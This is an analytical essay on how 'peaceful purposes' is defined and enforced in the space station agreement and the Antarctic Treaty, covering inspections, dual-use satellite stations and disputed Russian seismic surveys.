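In 1987, some members of Congress proposed banning operational tests of weapons on the station. They withdrew the proposal after an amendment narrowed the ban to tests that already broke American law or treaties. Congress instead passed a law that limited the station to "peaceful purposes" without defining the term, and Spradling considered this provision toothless.

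The space station partners signed an intergovernmental agreement on 29 September 1988. Gantt reports that they could not agree on the scope of "peaceful purposes" and, near the end of the talks, decided instead who would judge. Under the clause they adopted, the partner that provides an element of the station, such as a laboratory module, determines whether a use of that element is for peaceful purposes. The United States also exchanged letters with each partner about permissible military use.

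That makes the clause self-judging. If the Pentagon proposed an experiment in the American laboratory, the United States would decide whether it was peaceful, and could apply the non-aggressive reading it had used since 1962. Japan or Canada could object, but could not overrule the decision under the clause. The United States must still carry out its treaties in good faith, so it could not honestly approve a plainly aggressive use. In doubtful cases, though, the other partners have no agreed definition to prove its decision wrong.

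The clause also protects partners that hold a stricter view. Spradling thought the Pentagon was unlikely to use the Japanese module, partly because it would need Japan's permission. Japan could keep military research out of its own laboratory, but not out of the American one. But this protection depends on the partner's own policy. After Japan relaxed its meaning of "peaceful" in 2008, it could presumably approve military uses of its module it would once have refused, without changing the agreement or asking the other partners.

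## The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military measures and its inspections

The space station partners let each government decide whether its own use of a module was peaceful. Twenty-nine years earlier, by contrast, the governments active in Antarctica had put a ban on military measures next to the phrase "peaceful purposes only" and given one another the right to inspect any station on the continent for violations.

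### What Articles I and V prohibit

The first paragraph of Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits, among other things, "any measures of a military nature", such as bases and fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. The second paragraph permits the use of military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose.

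The words "such as" make the bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests only examples, so a government can't defend an army listening post by pointing out that it is missing from the list. "Inter alia", Latin for "among other things", also makes military measures only one part of what the article prohibits. William Muntean, who led an American inspection in 2020 as a State Department official, stresses this in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On his reading, the treaty could ban a non-military activity as non-peaceful. He gives no example, but a civilian expedition that sabotaged another country's station might be one.

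Article I of the Antarctic Treaty leaves almost no room for reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". It would prohibit an air force from installing a missile-warning radar in Antarctica, because the radar would be a measure of a military nature. This would be so even though the radar would threaten nobody and its owner could call it self-defence under the UN Charter. The owner would have to argue that the radar was not military at all, which is harder when an air force runs it for its own use.

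The permission in the second paragraph still depends on purpose. A navy ship may carry scientists and their fuel to a station but may not land marines there for an exercise. Several countries relied on their armed forces to reach Antarctica, so a ban on military hardware would have stopped much of the research the treaty was meant to protect.

Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, along with the disposal of radioactive waste. The ban applies whatever the purpose of the activity, so even a scientific explosion would violate it. Article V does not cover reactors, and the United States ran one at McMurdo, its main station, from 1962 to 1972. *Cold Calculations*, a history of the treaty's nuclear provisions, reports that the reactor had 438 malfunctions. The United States later shipped the reactor home, and then most of the soil it had contaminated.

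### The wording beside the Outer Space Treaty

The American drafters of the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty in 1966, but the two treaties differ on nearly every point that matters for enforcement.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Area reserved for peaceful use | Everything south of 60° South, but without affecting rights on the high seas | The Moon and other celestial bodies, but not orbit |
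| Military activities banned there | "Any measures of a military nature", with examples | Bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres |
| Military personnel and equipment | Both permitted for science or any other peaceful purpose | Personnel permitted on the same terms; any equipment "necessary for peaceful exploration" |
| Nuclear rule | No explosions and no radioactive waste | No nuclear weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space |
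| Visits by other parties | At any time, with no duty to warn the host | On celestial bodies only, after reasonable notice and "on a basis of reciprocity" |
| Information owed to others | Advance notice of expeditions, stations and military personnel and equipment | Reports "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" |

The Antarctic Treaty bans military measures in general, so a government cannot defend one on the grounds that the treaty does not list it. Lawyers dispute whether that argument works for defensive activities on the Moon, where the Outer Space Treaty lists the military activities it bans. The Outer Space Treaty's other main gap is orbit, which it does not reserve for peaceful purposes. The Antarctic ban covers the whole continent, so it leaves no similar gap, except perhaps at sea.

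The sea is an exception to the ban on military measures, because Article VI leaves states' high-seas rights intact. A warship can therefore probably patrol the Southern Ocean without breaking Article I, although it could not put a garrison ashore. CSIS overstates the treaty's reach when it describes the treaty's Antarctica as everything below 60° South, whether land, ice or water. During the negotiations, Argentina proposed extending the ban on nuclear explosions to the high seas, and the United States pressed it to withdraw the idea, according to *Cold Calculations*.

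The Antarctic wording is looser on military equipment, but this does less harm than it might, because a party must announce the equipment before bringing it and inspectors may then examine it.

### The southern states and the fear of bases

India proposed demilitarising Antarctica in February 1956. It feared that nuclear explosions there could dislodge the polar ice and disrupt the weather enough to stop the monsoon. American officials saw no scientific evidence for this, but they objected mainly because India's plan might restrict their own activities and set a precedent for disputed territory elsewhere. Governments with claims in Antarctica also opposed the plan, and India never put it to the General Assembly.

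Two years later the United States itself proposed demilitarising Antarctica. The International Geophysical Year had brought more Soviet scientists to the continent, and American officials worried about what would happen when it ended. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to claim territory. Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, answered that claims would alienate allies without removing the Soviets, and that a treaty that included them would be better. Donald Quarles, the defence official who had welcomed Sputnik's flights over other countries, warned the National Security Council against any agreement with the Soviet Union that the United States could not enforce. He expected enforcement to be expensive, with the United States paying for most of it.

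Secretary of State Dulles sided with Daniels, and on 24 March 1958 the State Department approached the eleven other governments that had been most active in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year.

The countries nearest Antarctica had the most to fear from military bases there. Herman Phleger, the lawyer who led the American delegation and chaired the 1959 conference, later recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could have reached southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctica. Seven governments claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty would stop them from enforcing their claims. According to CSIS, they insisted on Articles I and V so that no one could threaten their homelands from land they claimed but could not administer. Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, worried that nuclear power might one day make Antarctica habitable and attractive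 to the Soviet Union.

The peaceful-purposes clause caused little argument between the United States and the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) records a lunch at which Daniels went through the draft with the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, and neither thought they disagreed about peaceful use. Daniels explained that the United States and several other countries needed military personnel to continue their research. He suggested permitting such personnel for any peaceful purpose, not just science, so that they could also help with inspections. Menshikov remarked that this seemed new but did not appear to object.

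The final permission uses the wider wording that Daniels suggested. His reason was modest, but "any other peaceful purposes" covers much more than inspection, and the ban on military measures stops it from covering defence.

### The argument over peaceful nuclear explosions

The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959. The twelve delegations agreed from the start that Article I would rule out nuclear weapons tests. The State Department had advised its delegates to avoid an explicit ban on nuclear weapons, because the general ban already covered them.

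Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes were a separate question. Since 1957 the American Atomic Energy Commission had been studying, under Project Plowshare, whether they could dig canals and harbours or serve scientific exploration. A committee was due to take up the peaceful use of Antarctica on 19 October, according to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*. That day Argentina surprised the conference by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions "regardless of their character and purposes".

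Phleger objected that this would restrict freedom of research, which the treaty was supposed to guarantee. Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day under pressure from the nuclear powers and France, but the southern delegations kept raising the subject. Australia said the wind would carry fallout directly over millions of its people. Chile found it contradictory for a conference on peaceful use not to rule out tests that might kill people in neighbouring countries.

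On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise under which a state could set off a non-military nuclear device after notifying and consulting the other parties. The United States accepted this because, as Phleger understood it, consultation gave nobody a veto.

The Soviet Union wanted to delete the exception and keep the ban. In early November it argued that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, according to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. At the same meeting New Zealand ranked four options, putting a complete ban first and the Argentine-Australian text third. Argentina and Chile also preferred a complete ban.

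The Soviet argument was sound. Nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, even by inspecting the crater afterwards, so a state could have tested a warhead, called it seismology and met its duty to consult.

Soviet tactics made the argument harder to trust. The delegation said it would accept only a complete ban or no article on the subject. On 11 November it became willing to allow explosions if every party consented, and on 17 November it wanted to make the ban depend on future international agreements. British and American officials struggled to understand Moscow's aims, and some suspected it wanted to wreck the treaty.

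Argentine politics also put pressure on the American delegation. The United States had exploded nuclear devices high above the South Atlantic in 1958, and Argentine diplomats said that the public was still alarmed. On 10 November Argentina's Congress resolved that there should be no nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and its delegation again demanded a permanent ban. An American adviser worried that his country would seem to be fighting for the right to set off nuclear explosions there. Officials in Washington also realised, rather late, that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in doing so. But *Cold Calculations* finds that the Soviet Union's shifting demands were the main reason the United States changed its position. After those demands changed on 17 November, Phleger concluded that he could get a treaty only by giving up nuclear explosions of every kind. He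 accepted a ban on 24 November, and the delegations agreed on Article V four days later.

Historians differ about what the United States was trying to protect. Moore (2008) argues in *Particular generalisation* that it hoped to keep a right to conduct nuclear tests. *Cold Calculations* finds that weapons tests were never up for debate and that the delegation defended only peaceful explosions. The conference records support the second account. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because a country with a right to peaceful explosions could have tested a weapon and called it peaceful.

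The delegations thus gave up a use of nuclear explosions that some of them sincerely considered peaceful. They did so mainly because they feared fallout, but the ban also meant that inspectors did not have to judge an explosion's purpose.

### Why Washington and Moscow accepted inspection

The Soviet Union and the United States both accepted inspection in Antarctica with little difficulty, although the Soviet Union generally resisted foreign inspectors and American officials refused in 1962 to let anyone inspect their satellites before launch. By May 1959, Daniels and a Soviet diplomat had agreed that they could drop any limit on the number of observers, and Menshikov foresaw no major problem with the rest of the inspection provision.

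The United States wanted a working example of inspection because it was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union in Geneva, where verification was one of the disputed points. Phleger told the Senate that Antarctica would provide practical experience of international inspection. An unsigned note in his papers gives a tactical reason as well. The United States had always offered to ban nuclear weapons if inspection was adequate, so rejecting a treaty that provided it would have let Moscow question American sincerity. American negotiators also insisted that each country be able to inspect alone, because they had found multinational inspections difficult during the Korean War.

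The Soviet government's reasons are harder to establish, since most of the evidence comes from the other side. Relations had improved after Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, and British diplomats reported that the Soviet delegates were unusually co-operative. The treaty also gave the Soviet Union a vote in running Antarctica, from which the Joint Chiefs had wanted to exclude it. Probably neither power thought it had much to hide there, so each had little to lose by opening its stations.

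According to *Cold Calculations*, the Defense Department told the State Department that it could accept the Antarctic Treaty only if the treaty set no precedent for the peaceful uses of outer space. This fits the footnote that defence officials proposed in December 1959, which said that "peaceful" did not necessarily exclude military applications. In June 1960, Phleger told senators that the treaty did set a precedent for space law. He was partly right. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty adapted its language for the Moon in 1966 but, as the Pentagon wanted, did not apply it to orbit.

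### How the right of inspection works

Only consultative parties may appoint observers under Article VII. The twelve original signatories always have this status, while a country that joined later has it as long as it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Half of the treaty's 58 parties were consultative parties in May 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026). The others must rely on what the inspecting states report.

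A government that wants to inspect appoints its own nationals and sends their names to the other consultative parties. It does not have to say where they are going, when they will arrive or what they suspect. Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". All stations, installations and equipment must be open to them, as must ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points.

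The host has no right to refuse an inspection, even if the observers' government runs no station that the host could visit in return. On the Moon, the word "reciprocity" might support a refusal on that ground. Only the observers' own country has jurisdiction over them while they are doing their work, so the host cannot arrest them.

Consultative parties may also observe any area from the air at any time. Australia inspected Russia's Molodezhnaya station this way in 2010.

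Separately, every party must give the others advance notice of three things:

- expeditions by its ships or nationals, and any that set out from its territory
- stations that its nationals occupy
- military personnel or equipment that it intends to bring

The last of these supports the permission in Article I. A military transport aircraft may fly in supplies for scientists, but other governments should know about it beforehand. An inspector can then compare the notice with what is on the runway. Observers' reports go to the consultative parties.

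In October 1961 the US Navy asked what "complete freedom of access" required its people to do if a foreign observer wanted to read classified papers. Owen, a State Department official, circulated rules under which Americans would let an observer see only enough of a secret document to confirm that it was a document (Owen 1961). Stations and ships would also carry as few such papers as possible. He called this one of the first examples of "inspection law".

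The rule is defensible, because Article VII opens areas, stations and equipment to inspection and does not mention files. But it weakens inspection where purpose matters most, since an observer may examine a radio receiver and still be unable to read the orders that explain what it is for.

### Sixty inspections

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, visiting the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and co-operative there. The Americans and others published their findings instead of classifying them. This friendly start probably helped, because if governments had inspected only when they suspected a violation, each visit would have amounted to an accusation.

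The treaty's secretariat had recorded 60 inspections by early 2024, according to CSIS. Only 13 took place before 1985, and the United States carried out eight of them. Twelve countries conducted inspections in the first three decades, compared with 22 in the next three. The United States has inspected most often, 17 times. Britain has inspected the most sites, covering 138 in eight inspections, usually with partners. Russia carried out two joint inspections with the United States in 2012. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015.

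Claimant states mostly inspect the areas they claim, which they know and can reach. Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside their claims, and Britain has done so only twice. These three claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, so stations there are probably inspected far more often than stations elsewhere.

Some Antarctic stations go decades without an inspection on the ground. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* covers six facilities that an Australian team visited in January and early February of that year. Nobody had inspected four of them before: South Korea's Jang Bogo station, two Chinese sites and a new Belarusian station. Inspectors had last visited one of the other two, Molodezhnaya, in 1983, according to the Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. A government that wanted to hide something there would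 have had 37 years between ground inspections, with only one overflight in that time.

Most of what inspectors now examine has little to do with armed forces. The parties' standard checklist for permanent stations begins with the station's main aim, its future plans, how many people are present, how many of them are scientists, and whether the operator has shared the required information. Inspectors also check compliance with the treaty's environmental protocol, in force since 1998. In December 2012, a British, Dutch and Spanish team spent two weeks visiting twelve permanent bases, three unoccupied ones, three historic sites, four cruise ships, a yacht and a wreck, according to the UK Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Antarctic Treaty Inspections Programme Report 2012* (2013).

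No inspection is publicly known to have found a military breach. The 2020 Australian team reported a high level of compliance, and the American team that summer found no violation of the peaceful-purposes rules. Sixty inspections in six decades are good evidence that nobody has built an obvious base or fortification, which would be hard to hide from visitors, supply crews and satellites. They are weaker evidence about small or concealed military uses, because most stations have no inspector present on most days.

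### The American inspection of 2020

Muntean describes an inspection that he led. In December 2019 the United States told the other parties the names of its inspectors and their agencies, but not where they were going. The team included security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and experts in polar science, logistics and the environment from two civilian agencies. Before leaving, they studied the information the operators had filed with the treaty's secretariat.

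They chose the Ross Sea, where much had changed since the last American inspection in 2012. South Korea had opened Jang Bogo in 2014, Italy was building a runway near its Mario Zucchelli station, and China was building a year-round station on Inexpressible Island. The team also inspected a specially protected natural area, partly to show that environmental protection does not exempt a place from inspection. New Zealand claims this region, but the Americans did not tell it about the trip, because no country's claim can limit the right to inspect.

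The inspectors notified all three stations about 36 hours before reaching the first, Jang Bogo. Staff at each station welcomed them and let them into every part of it. The inspectors found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, which Article I allows if they are there for a peaceful purpose.

In their report, the inspectors worried mainly that an emergency at one of the stations would draw people and supplies away from McMurdo, some 200 miles from Mario Zucchelli. They encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its neighbours and urged China to submit a final environmental evaluation of its new station, which it did in October 2021. The United States published the report.

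Muntean is not a neutral judge of his own inspection, but the Australians also reported a warm welcome and good compliance when they visited Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island on 5 January, during the same Antarctic summer. Their agreement makes the findings more credible. The visits also show how little the inspecting states co-ordinate, since two teams examined the same sites in one season while other sites had gone decades without an inspection.

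### What inspections can miss

Distance and weather limit how often countries inspect Antarctic stations. Australia's six inspections in 2020 required a 10,000-kilometre journey, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. CSIS recommends that the United States inspect every three to five years and share the cost with partners. Even at that pace, many years could pass between American inspections of the same station.

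The treaty does not require inspection teams to announce their visits, but they customarily do so to avoid disrupting research or causing a transport emergency. In 36 hours a station could hide documents, switch off a receiver or pack away a small device, but it could not remove a runway, a missile or a large radar. Advance notice therefore weakens an inspection only slightly when inspectors are looking for the things that worried governments in 1959, but more when the suspicious item is electronic.

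Electronics are difficult to inspect even when a station gets no warning. A dish antenna that receives scientific data may also serve military satellites, and inspectors cannot tell from its appearance who uses the signal. According to the U.S. State Department, one American team consisted of officials responsible for ocean affairs, arms verification, law, environmental protection and science. Such a team can judge whether a station is what its operators say it is, but it would need signals engineers to judge what a receiver can do. Only one of the two inspections the United States has conducted since 2013 included national security officials. CSIS wants inspections to focus more on telescopes, communications equipment and satellite infrastructure.

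The system of advance notice works less well than the inspections. Since 2012 the parties have filed their information through an online exchange. In 2023 they learned that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had submitted an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, although it later supplied reports for two seasons. The treaty expressly requires parties to report their military personnel and equipment, but almost none do. An inspector who meets soldiers at a station may therefore have no declaration to check them against and have to rely largely on the host's account of what they are doing.

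Daily Maverick reports that the parties adopted an agreement on transparency and information exchange at their May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, and that the preliminary report of the meeting appeared within a month. Publishing reports sooner lets outsiders see earlier which governments are complaining about the missing military declarations, but it will not supply the declarations themselves.

If an inspector found a military installation, the treaty would impose no penalty. NTI notes that no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, calls Antarctica a "self-policing continent" where states apply their own laws to their activities. The inspecting government could publish its evidence and raise the matter with the other parties. But measures adopted at their meetings need the approval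 of every consultative party, so an accused state with that status could block them. The International Court of Justice could hear the dispute only if all sides agreed.

That leaves embarrassment and diplomatic pressure. China's environmental evaluation suggests that an inspector's request can have some effect, although a government gives up much less by finishing a document than by dismantling a radar it considers important to its defence.

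## Satellite stations and oil surveys: where the Antarctic rules are under strain

Inspectors have never reported finding a military base in Antarctica, but governments now argue about equipment that is harder to classify. Some research stations have antennas that serve satellites with both military and civilian users. A Russian ship has spent decades mapping the rock under the Southern Ocean for a state company, which sometimes calls the work pure science and sometimes an assessment of oil and gas.

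### Why satellite operators want polar stations

Many satellites that photograph the Earth or observe its weather pass near both poles on each of about fourteen daily orbits. A ground station can exchange data with a satellite only while it is above the station's horizon, usually for about ten minutes at a time. Because the Earth turns beneath the satellites, a station far from the poles misses most of the orbits. According to eoPortal, a reference site on satellites, a Norwegian station on Svalbard, in the Arctic, can reach all fourteen.

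An operator that adds a station in Antarctica can contact most such satellites twice per orbit, according to KSAT's *Troll in Antarctica*. KSAT (Kongsberg Satellite Services) runs the stations on Svalbard and at Troll, Norway's Antarctic base. More frequent contact lets customers get images sooner and lets controllers send commands without waiting for the satellite to come round again.

Antarctic stations also help make satellite navigation more accurate, both for civilian uses such as guiding fishing boats and for military uses such as guiding missiles. A receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites, so any error in a satellite's predicted orbit or clock causes an error in that position. Operators compare the signals that arrive at precisely surveyed reference stations with those they expected, and send corrections to the satellites. Stations in the far south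 can track satellites on parts of their orbits that aren't visible from northern countries.

A satellite station receives data by radio and usually forwards it to another continent for processing. It works the same way whether the data shows clouds or an airfield. If the satellite's owner encrypts the data, even the station's technicians may not know what it contains.

### Zhongshan and Troll

Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, reports that Chinese army specialists helped build a pier and a high-frequency radar at China's Zhongshan station in East Antarctica in 2007–08. In 2013–14 an army logistics expert reportedly supported work in Antarctica on BeiDou-2, a Chinese counterpart to GPS. Szpak relies here on the political scientist Anne-Marie Brady, who found that China had publicly acknowledged the army's part in the building work at home but omitted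 it from its reports under the Antarctic Treaty. Critics allege that the radar could interfere with American satellites and that China's polar stations help guide missiles.

China has responded publicly in general terms. According to CSIS, when China opened Qinling, its fifth Antarctic station, in February 2024, its foreign ministry said the station would contribute to scientific understanding and help advance peace.

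The omissions are the strongest part of the case against China, because the treaty requires notice of military personnel even when their work is permitted. Szpak notes that Brazil, India, Japan and Peru all mentioned military personnel or vessels in their 2024–25 reports, so compliance may be better than CSIS's account suggests. The radar allegation is weaker, because scientists commonly use high-frequency radars to study the upper atmosphere and Szpak gives no evidence that this one has disrupted a satellite.

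Norway's satellite station at Troll began with an American contract. Kongsberg's *Establishing satellite station in the Antarctic* announced that KSAT would build the station after agreeing to control the OrbView-5 satellite and download its data for Orbimage, a Virginia company. The contract was worth 43 million kroner at first and potentially 199 million over ten years. One of KSAT's two owners is Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace. The satellite was also called NextView 2, after a programme in which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the US Defense Department, helped pay for commercial satellites in return for images.

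According to Fandom's NASA Wiki, a weak source, someone asked when the station was planned whether downloading satellite data would violate the Antarctic Treaty, and Norway's foreign ministry said it would not. The wiki does not give the ministry's reasons. KSAT says Troll focuses on data for meteorology and climate research.

The Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal has made a more specific allegation about KSAT's station on Svalbard, where a different treaty forbids warlike use. According to the encyclopaedia article *Svalbard Satellite Station*, he found that an Italian company had sold the Italian armed forces a Landsat image taken during the Libyan civil war. Landsat is a civilian American programme that uses the station. The station's staff would have had no reason to treat Landsat data as military, because the military use began with a sale elsewhere.

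Norway has been more open about Troll than China has about Zhongshan, since Kongsberg publicly named its customer and the satellite, but openness does not make the use civilian. If a Chinese company had built an Antarctic station to control a satellite that the Chinese army had helped fund, Western critics would probably have called it dual-use too.

### What an inspector could learn from an antenna

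A well-equipped inspection team could check which frequencies a ground station uses and whether it transmits or only receives. The team could also work out which satellites a dish was following by recording where it pointed and when, then comparing this with published orbits. If the dish tracked a satellite missing from the operator's list, that would be evidence of concealment.

An inspection team could not read an encrypted stream or follow the data to its users overseas, and it has no clear right to see the operator's contracts. American inspectors found no military equipment at Qinling in 2020, but China only opened the station in 2024, so their report does not cover what its antennas do now.

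Even complete information might not settle whether a station is lawful, because Article I of the Antarctic Treaty has no rule for a facility that serves military and civilian users at the same time. A navigation reference station does this, whereas the Paris taxis that Cheng discussed carried either soldiers or ordinary passengers.

In *Is Antarctica demilitarised?* (ASPI Strategist, 2013), the security scholar Sam Bateman thought that using Antarctic bases to control offensive weapons would be worse than other military uses. He also proposed that states report contractors and other civilians who do essentially military work, because states can easily avoid a duty to report soldiers by sending civilians instead. His proposal would close this gap, although each government would still decide which of its civilians were doing military work.

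Bateman also wrote that military operations do not necessarily breach a peaceful-purposes provision. Many lawyers accept this for orbit, but it is hard to reconcile with a treaty that bans "any measures of a military nature". Szpak makes a similar slip in *Antarctica and U.S. Policy* (2025), where she says the treaty lets military personnel work in Antarctica for "non-aggressive purposes", although the treaty's word is "peaceful". She probably did not mean to endorse the non-aggressive reading, since she says in her other article that the treaty prohibits all military activities. Still, the vocabulary of space law has begun to appear in descriptions of Antarctica.

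### Research and prospecting under Article 7

The dispute about the Russian ship concerns the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which the treaty parties signed in Madrid in 1991. Its Article 7 reads, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The exemption depends on the activity's purpose. The protocol does not define scientific research, and Szpak notes that in practice each state decides for itself where research ends and prospecting begins.

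The ban has no expiry date. From 2048 any consultative party can call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban continues unless a binding system for regulating mining replaces it.

Three years earlier, the 1988 *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* had defined prospecting as activities "aimed at identifying areas of mineral resource potential for possible exploration and development". The definition included geophysical surveys but excluded scientific research, so two ships could make identical surveys with only one of them prospecting. The convention never came into force because France and Australia refused to sign it.

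Both kinds of survey start with the same method. A ship tows airguns, which release bursts of compressed air, and a long cable of underwater microphones that record the echoes from layers of rock. Academic geologists use the images to reconstruct how continents broke apart. Oil geologists look for sediments buried deeply enough to produce oil, and for layers that could trap it.

Survey lines tens of kilometres apart can show the history of a sedimentary basin and whether it is worth surveying more closely. A company choosing where to drill needs lines a few kilometres apart, then usually a three-dimensional survey with much closer tracks, and finally wells. Wide spacing is therefore evidence against advanced exploration, but it is compatible with prospecting as the 1988 convention defined it.

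Publication is another clue to a survey's purpose. The Antarctic Treaty requires parties to exchange scientific results and make them freely available as far as practicable, whereas an oil company has reason to keep its data secret. But a state can publish a survey and still use it to plan future mining.

Western governments blurred the same line between research and oil surveying before the protocol existed. Behrendt (1984), in *Are There Petroleum Resources in Antarctica?*, reported that a US Geological Survey ship had collected seismic data in the Ross Sea that year, as other countries had done elsewhere off Antarctica. He treated this work as research but used it to discuss whether Antarctica had oil.

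### The voyages of the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*

The *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* belongs to the Polar Marine Geosurvey Expedition, a subsidiary of the Russian state geological company Rosgeo. In early 2020 it surveyed the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off Queen Maud Land, towing a seven-kilometre cable. Rosgeo (2020) announced that the survey aimed to explore the geological structure "and to assess the oil-and-gas bearing prospects of the Antarctic Shelf". The ship completed 3,450 kilometres of seismic lines and a separate magnetic survey of 950 kilometres. S&P Global's *Russia stokes political tensions with hunt for Antarctic oil* (2020) reported 4,400 kilometres of new seismic lines, apparently by including the magnetic survey.

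Rosgeo said its Antarctic marine surveys totalled more than 140,000 kilometres. It had worked mainly in a sector of 4.5 million square kilometres on the Indian Ocean side. Survey lines of that length, spread evenly over the sector, would be about 32 kilometres apart. This is only a rough estimate, because surveyors concentrate on promising basins, but such wide spacing suggests reconnaissance rather than preparation for drilling.

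The company also estimated that the basins it had identified could hold about 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons. Coleman (2024), a journalist at S&P Global, converts this to 511 billion barrels and contrasts it with a 1992 American estimate of 19 billion barrels of recoverable oil in Antarctica, of which perhaps 6 billion lay in fields big enough to exploit commercially. The Russian figure is not an estimate of reserves, because nobody has shown that any oil in Antarctica could be extracted profitably.

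The subsidiary's annual reports are better evidence of purpose than the estimate. Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*, quotes the 2017 report, in which the company described its work as "of a geopolitical nature" and said it guaranteed Russia a full part in any future development of Antarctic minerals. In the 2022 report, the company cited an August 2020 government decree that set the goal of building an information base for forecasting the continent's "mineral resource potential". Both passages come close to the 1988 definition of prospecting.

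Rosgeo denies that it is prospecting. In May 2024 it said it followed Article 7 strictly and that all its Antarctic work, including the ship's, had "an exclusively scientific character". It listed the ship's tasks as studying the origin and structure of Antarctica and how the Earth's crust formed there, but did not include the oil and gas assessment it had announced four years earlier.

The surveys have produced scientific results. Walters notes that a 2025 paper led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used the ship's 1994 data to help explain the origin of an underwater plateau. Russian geologists also still publish Antarctic work, such as *Results of large-scale ground magnetic survey on the Broknes Peninsula* (Gorelik, Senchina and Ushakov, 2025), which covers a survey on land. But scientific value does not rule out prospecting, because the same survey lines can serve both purposes.

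The surveys also began before the ban. The CIA's *Soviet Interests in Antarctic Mineral Resources* describes a Soviet research plan for 1971–75 that emphasised geological surveys and practical uses of the region, and Rosgeo dates its marine work to the late 1970s. The governments that negotiated Article 7 therefore had good reason to expect disputes about what counted as research, but they left "research" undefined.

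### The British inquiry

A House of Commons sub-committee heard evidence on the surveys in 2024. Britain has a particular interest because the ship has also worked in the Weddell Sea, off territory Britain claims. Daily Maverick's *Russia’s Antarctic ‘prospecting’ links via SA warrant deeper scrutiny* (2024) counted at least six visits there since 2011.

Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics, warned the sub-committee that the data "could be construed to be prospecting rather than scientific research", as Coleman reports. Daniela Portella Sampaio, who studies Antarctic governance, told the 5 February session that scientists were best placed to judge which research was genuine (the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024)). Scientists could say whether a survey answered a worthwhile question, but they would find it harder to say what else its sponsor wanted from it.

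Mixed motives are normal in Antarctica. Dodds said that every consultative party uses its stations to establish a presence as well as to do research, and that the British Antarctic Survey has always had both tasks. Voting status also depends on research, which gives governments a political reason to pay for science. If Article 7 or Article I required a purely scientific motive, few national programmes would comply.

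David Rutley, a Foreign Office minister, told the Environmental Audit Committee on 8 May that Russia had repeatedly assured treaty meetings that its surveys were scientific, and had joined the other parties in reaffirming the ban in 2023 (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Jane Rumble, who headed the Foreign Office's polar department, said she saw no evidence of a breach and that surveying and "actual exploitation" need different equipment.

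Rumble was right about equipment, but Article 7 bans every activity relating to minerals except research, so prospecting is illegal even if nobody ever drills. Walters makes this objection, and it follows from the article's text, though she is not a neutral observer because her newspaper's reporting helped start the controversy. She also searched the treaty's database and found only one written Russian assurance, from 2002, but Russian delegates may have given others orally.

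The Environmental Audit Committee's *The UK and the Antarctic environment* (2025) was stricter than the government. According to Walters, it treated prospecting as banned, concluded that the nature and intent of the surveys cast doubt on Russia's compliance, and called for full disclosure of the data. The government agreed to press Russia to reaffirm the ban on mining and prospecting. Yet in October 2025 the Foreign Office told Walters that it supported "the ban on the commercial exploitation of minerals", which is only part of what Article 7 prohibits. If the government keeps describing the ban this way, it will be easier for others to treat prospecting as permitted.

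The remaining checks are weak too. The British minister Stephen Doughty told Parliament in April 2025 that all Antarctic activities are subject to environmental impact assessment (Parallel Parliament's *Antarctica* (2025)), but Walters found no assessment for the *Karpinsky* since 2001. Inspectors have a right to board a ship only when it is loading or unloading in Antarctica, and a survey ship that sails from Cape Town may never do either there. If inspectors did board it, they would find the same airguns and cables that an academic vessel carries.

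### What the treaty meetings did

The consultative parties met in Milan in June 2025 and in Hiroshima in May 2026, but they do not seem to have ruled on the Russian surveys or on satellite stations at either meeting. The 2026 agreement on transparency could help with both if it leads governments to declare more about their equipment and publish more data, but it does not define prospecting or dual-use research.

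Russia or China could have blocked a finding against itself. Russia's delegation in Milan included Pavel Lunev, who has led the Russian Antarctic Expedition since 2023 and is a former senior executive of the company that runs the *Karpinsky*. Dodds told MPs that parties often stop short of pressing a dispute because they don't want to damage consensus publicly.

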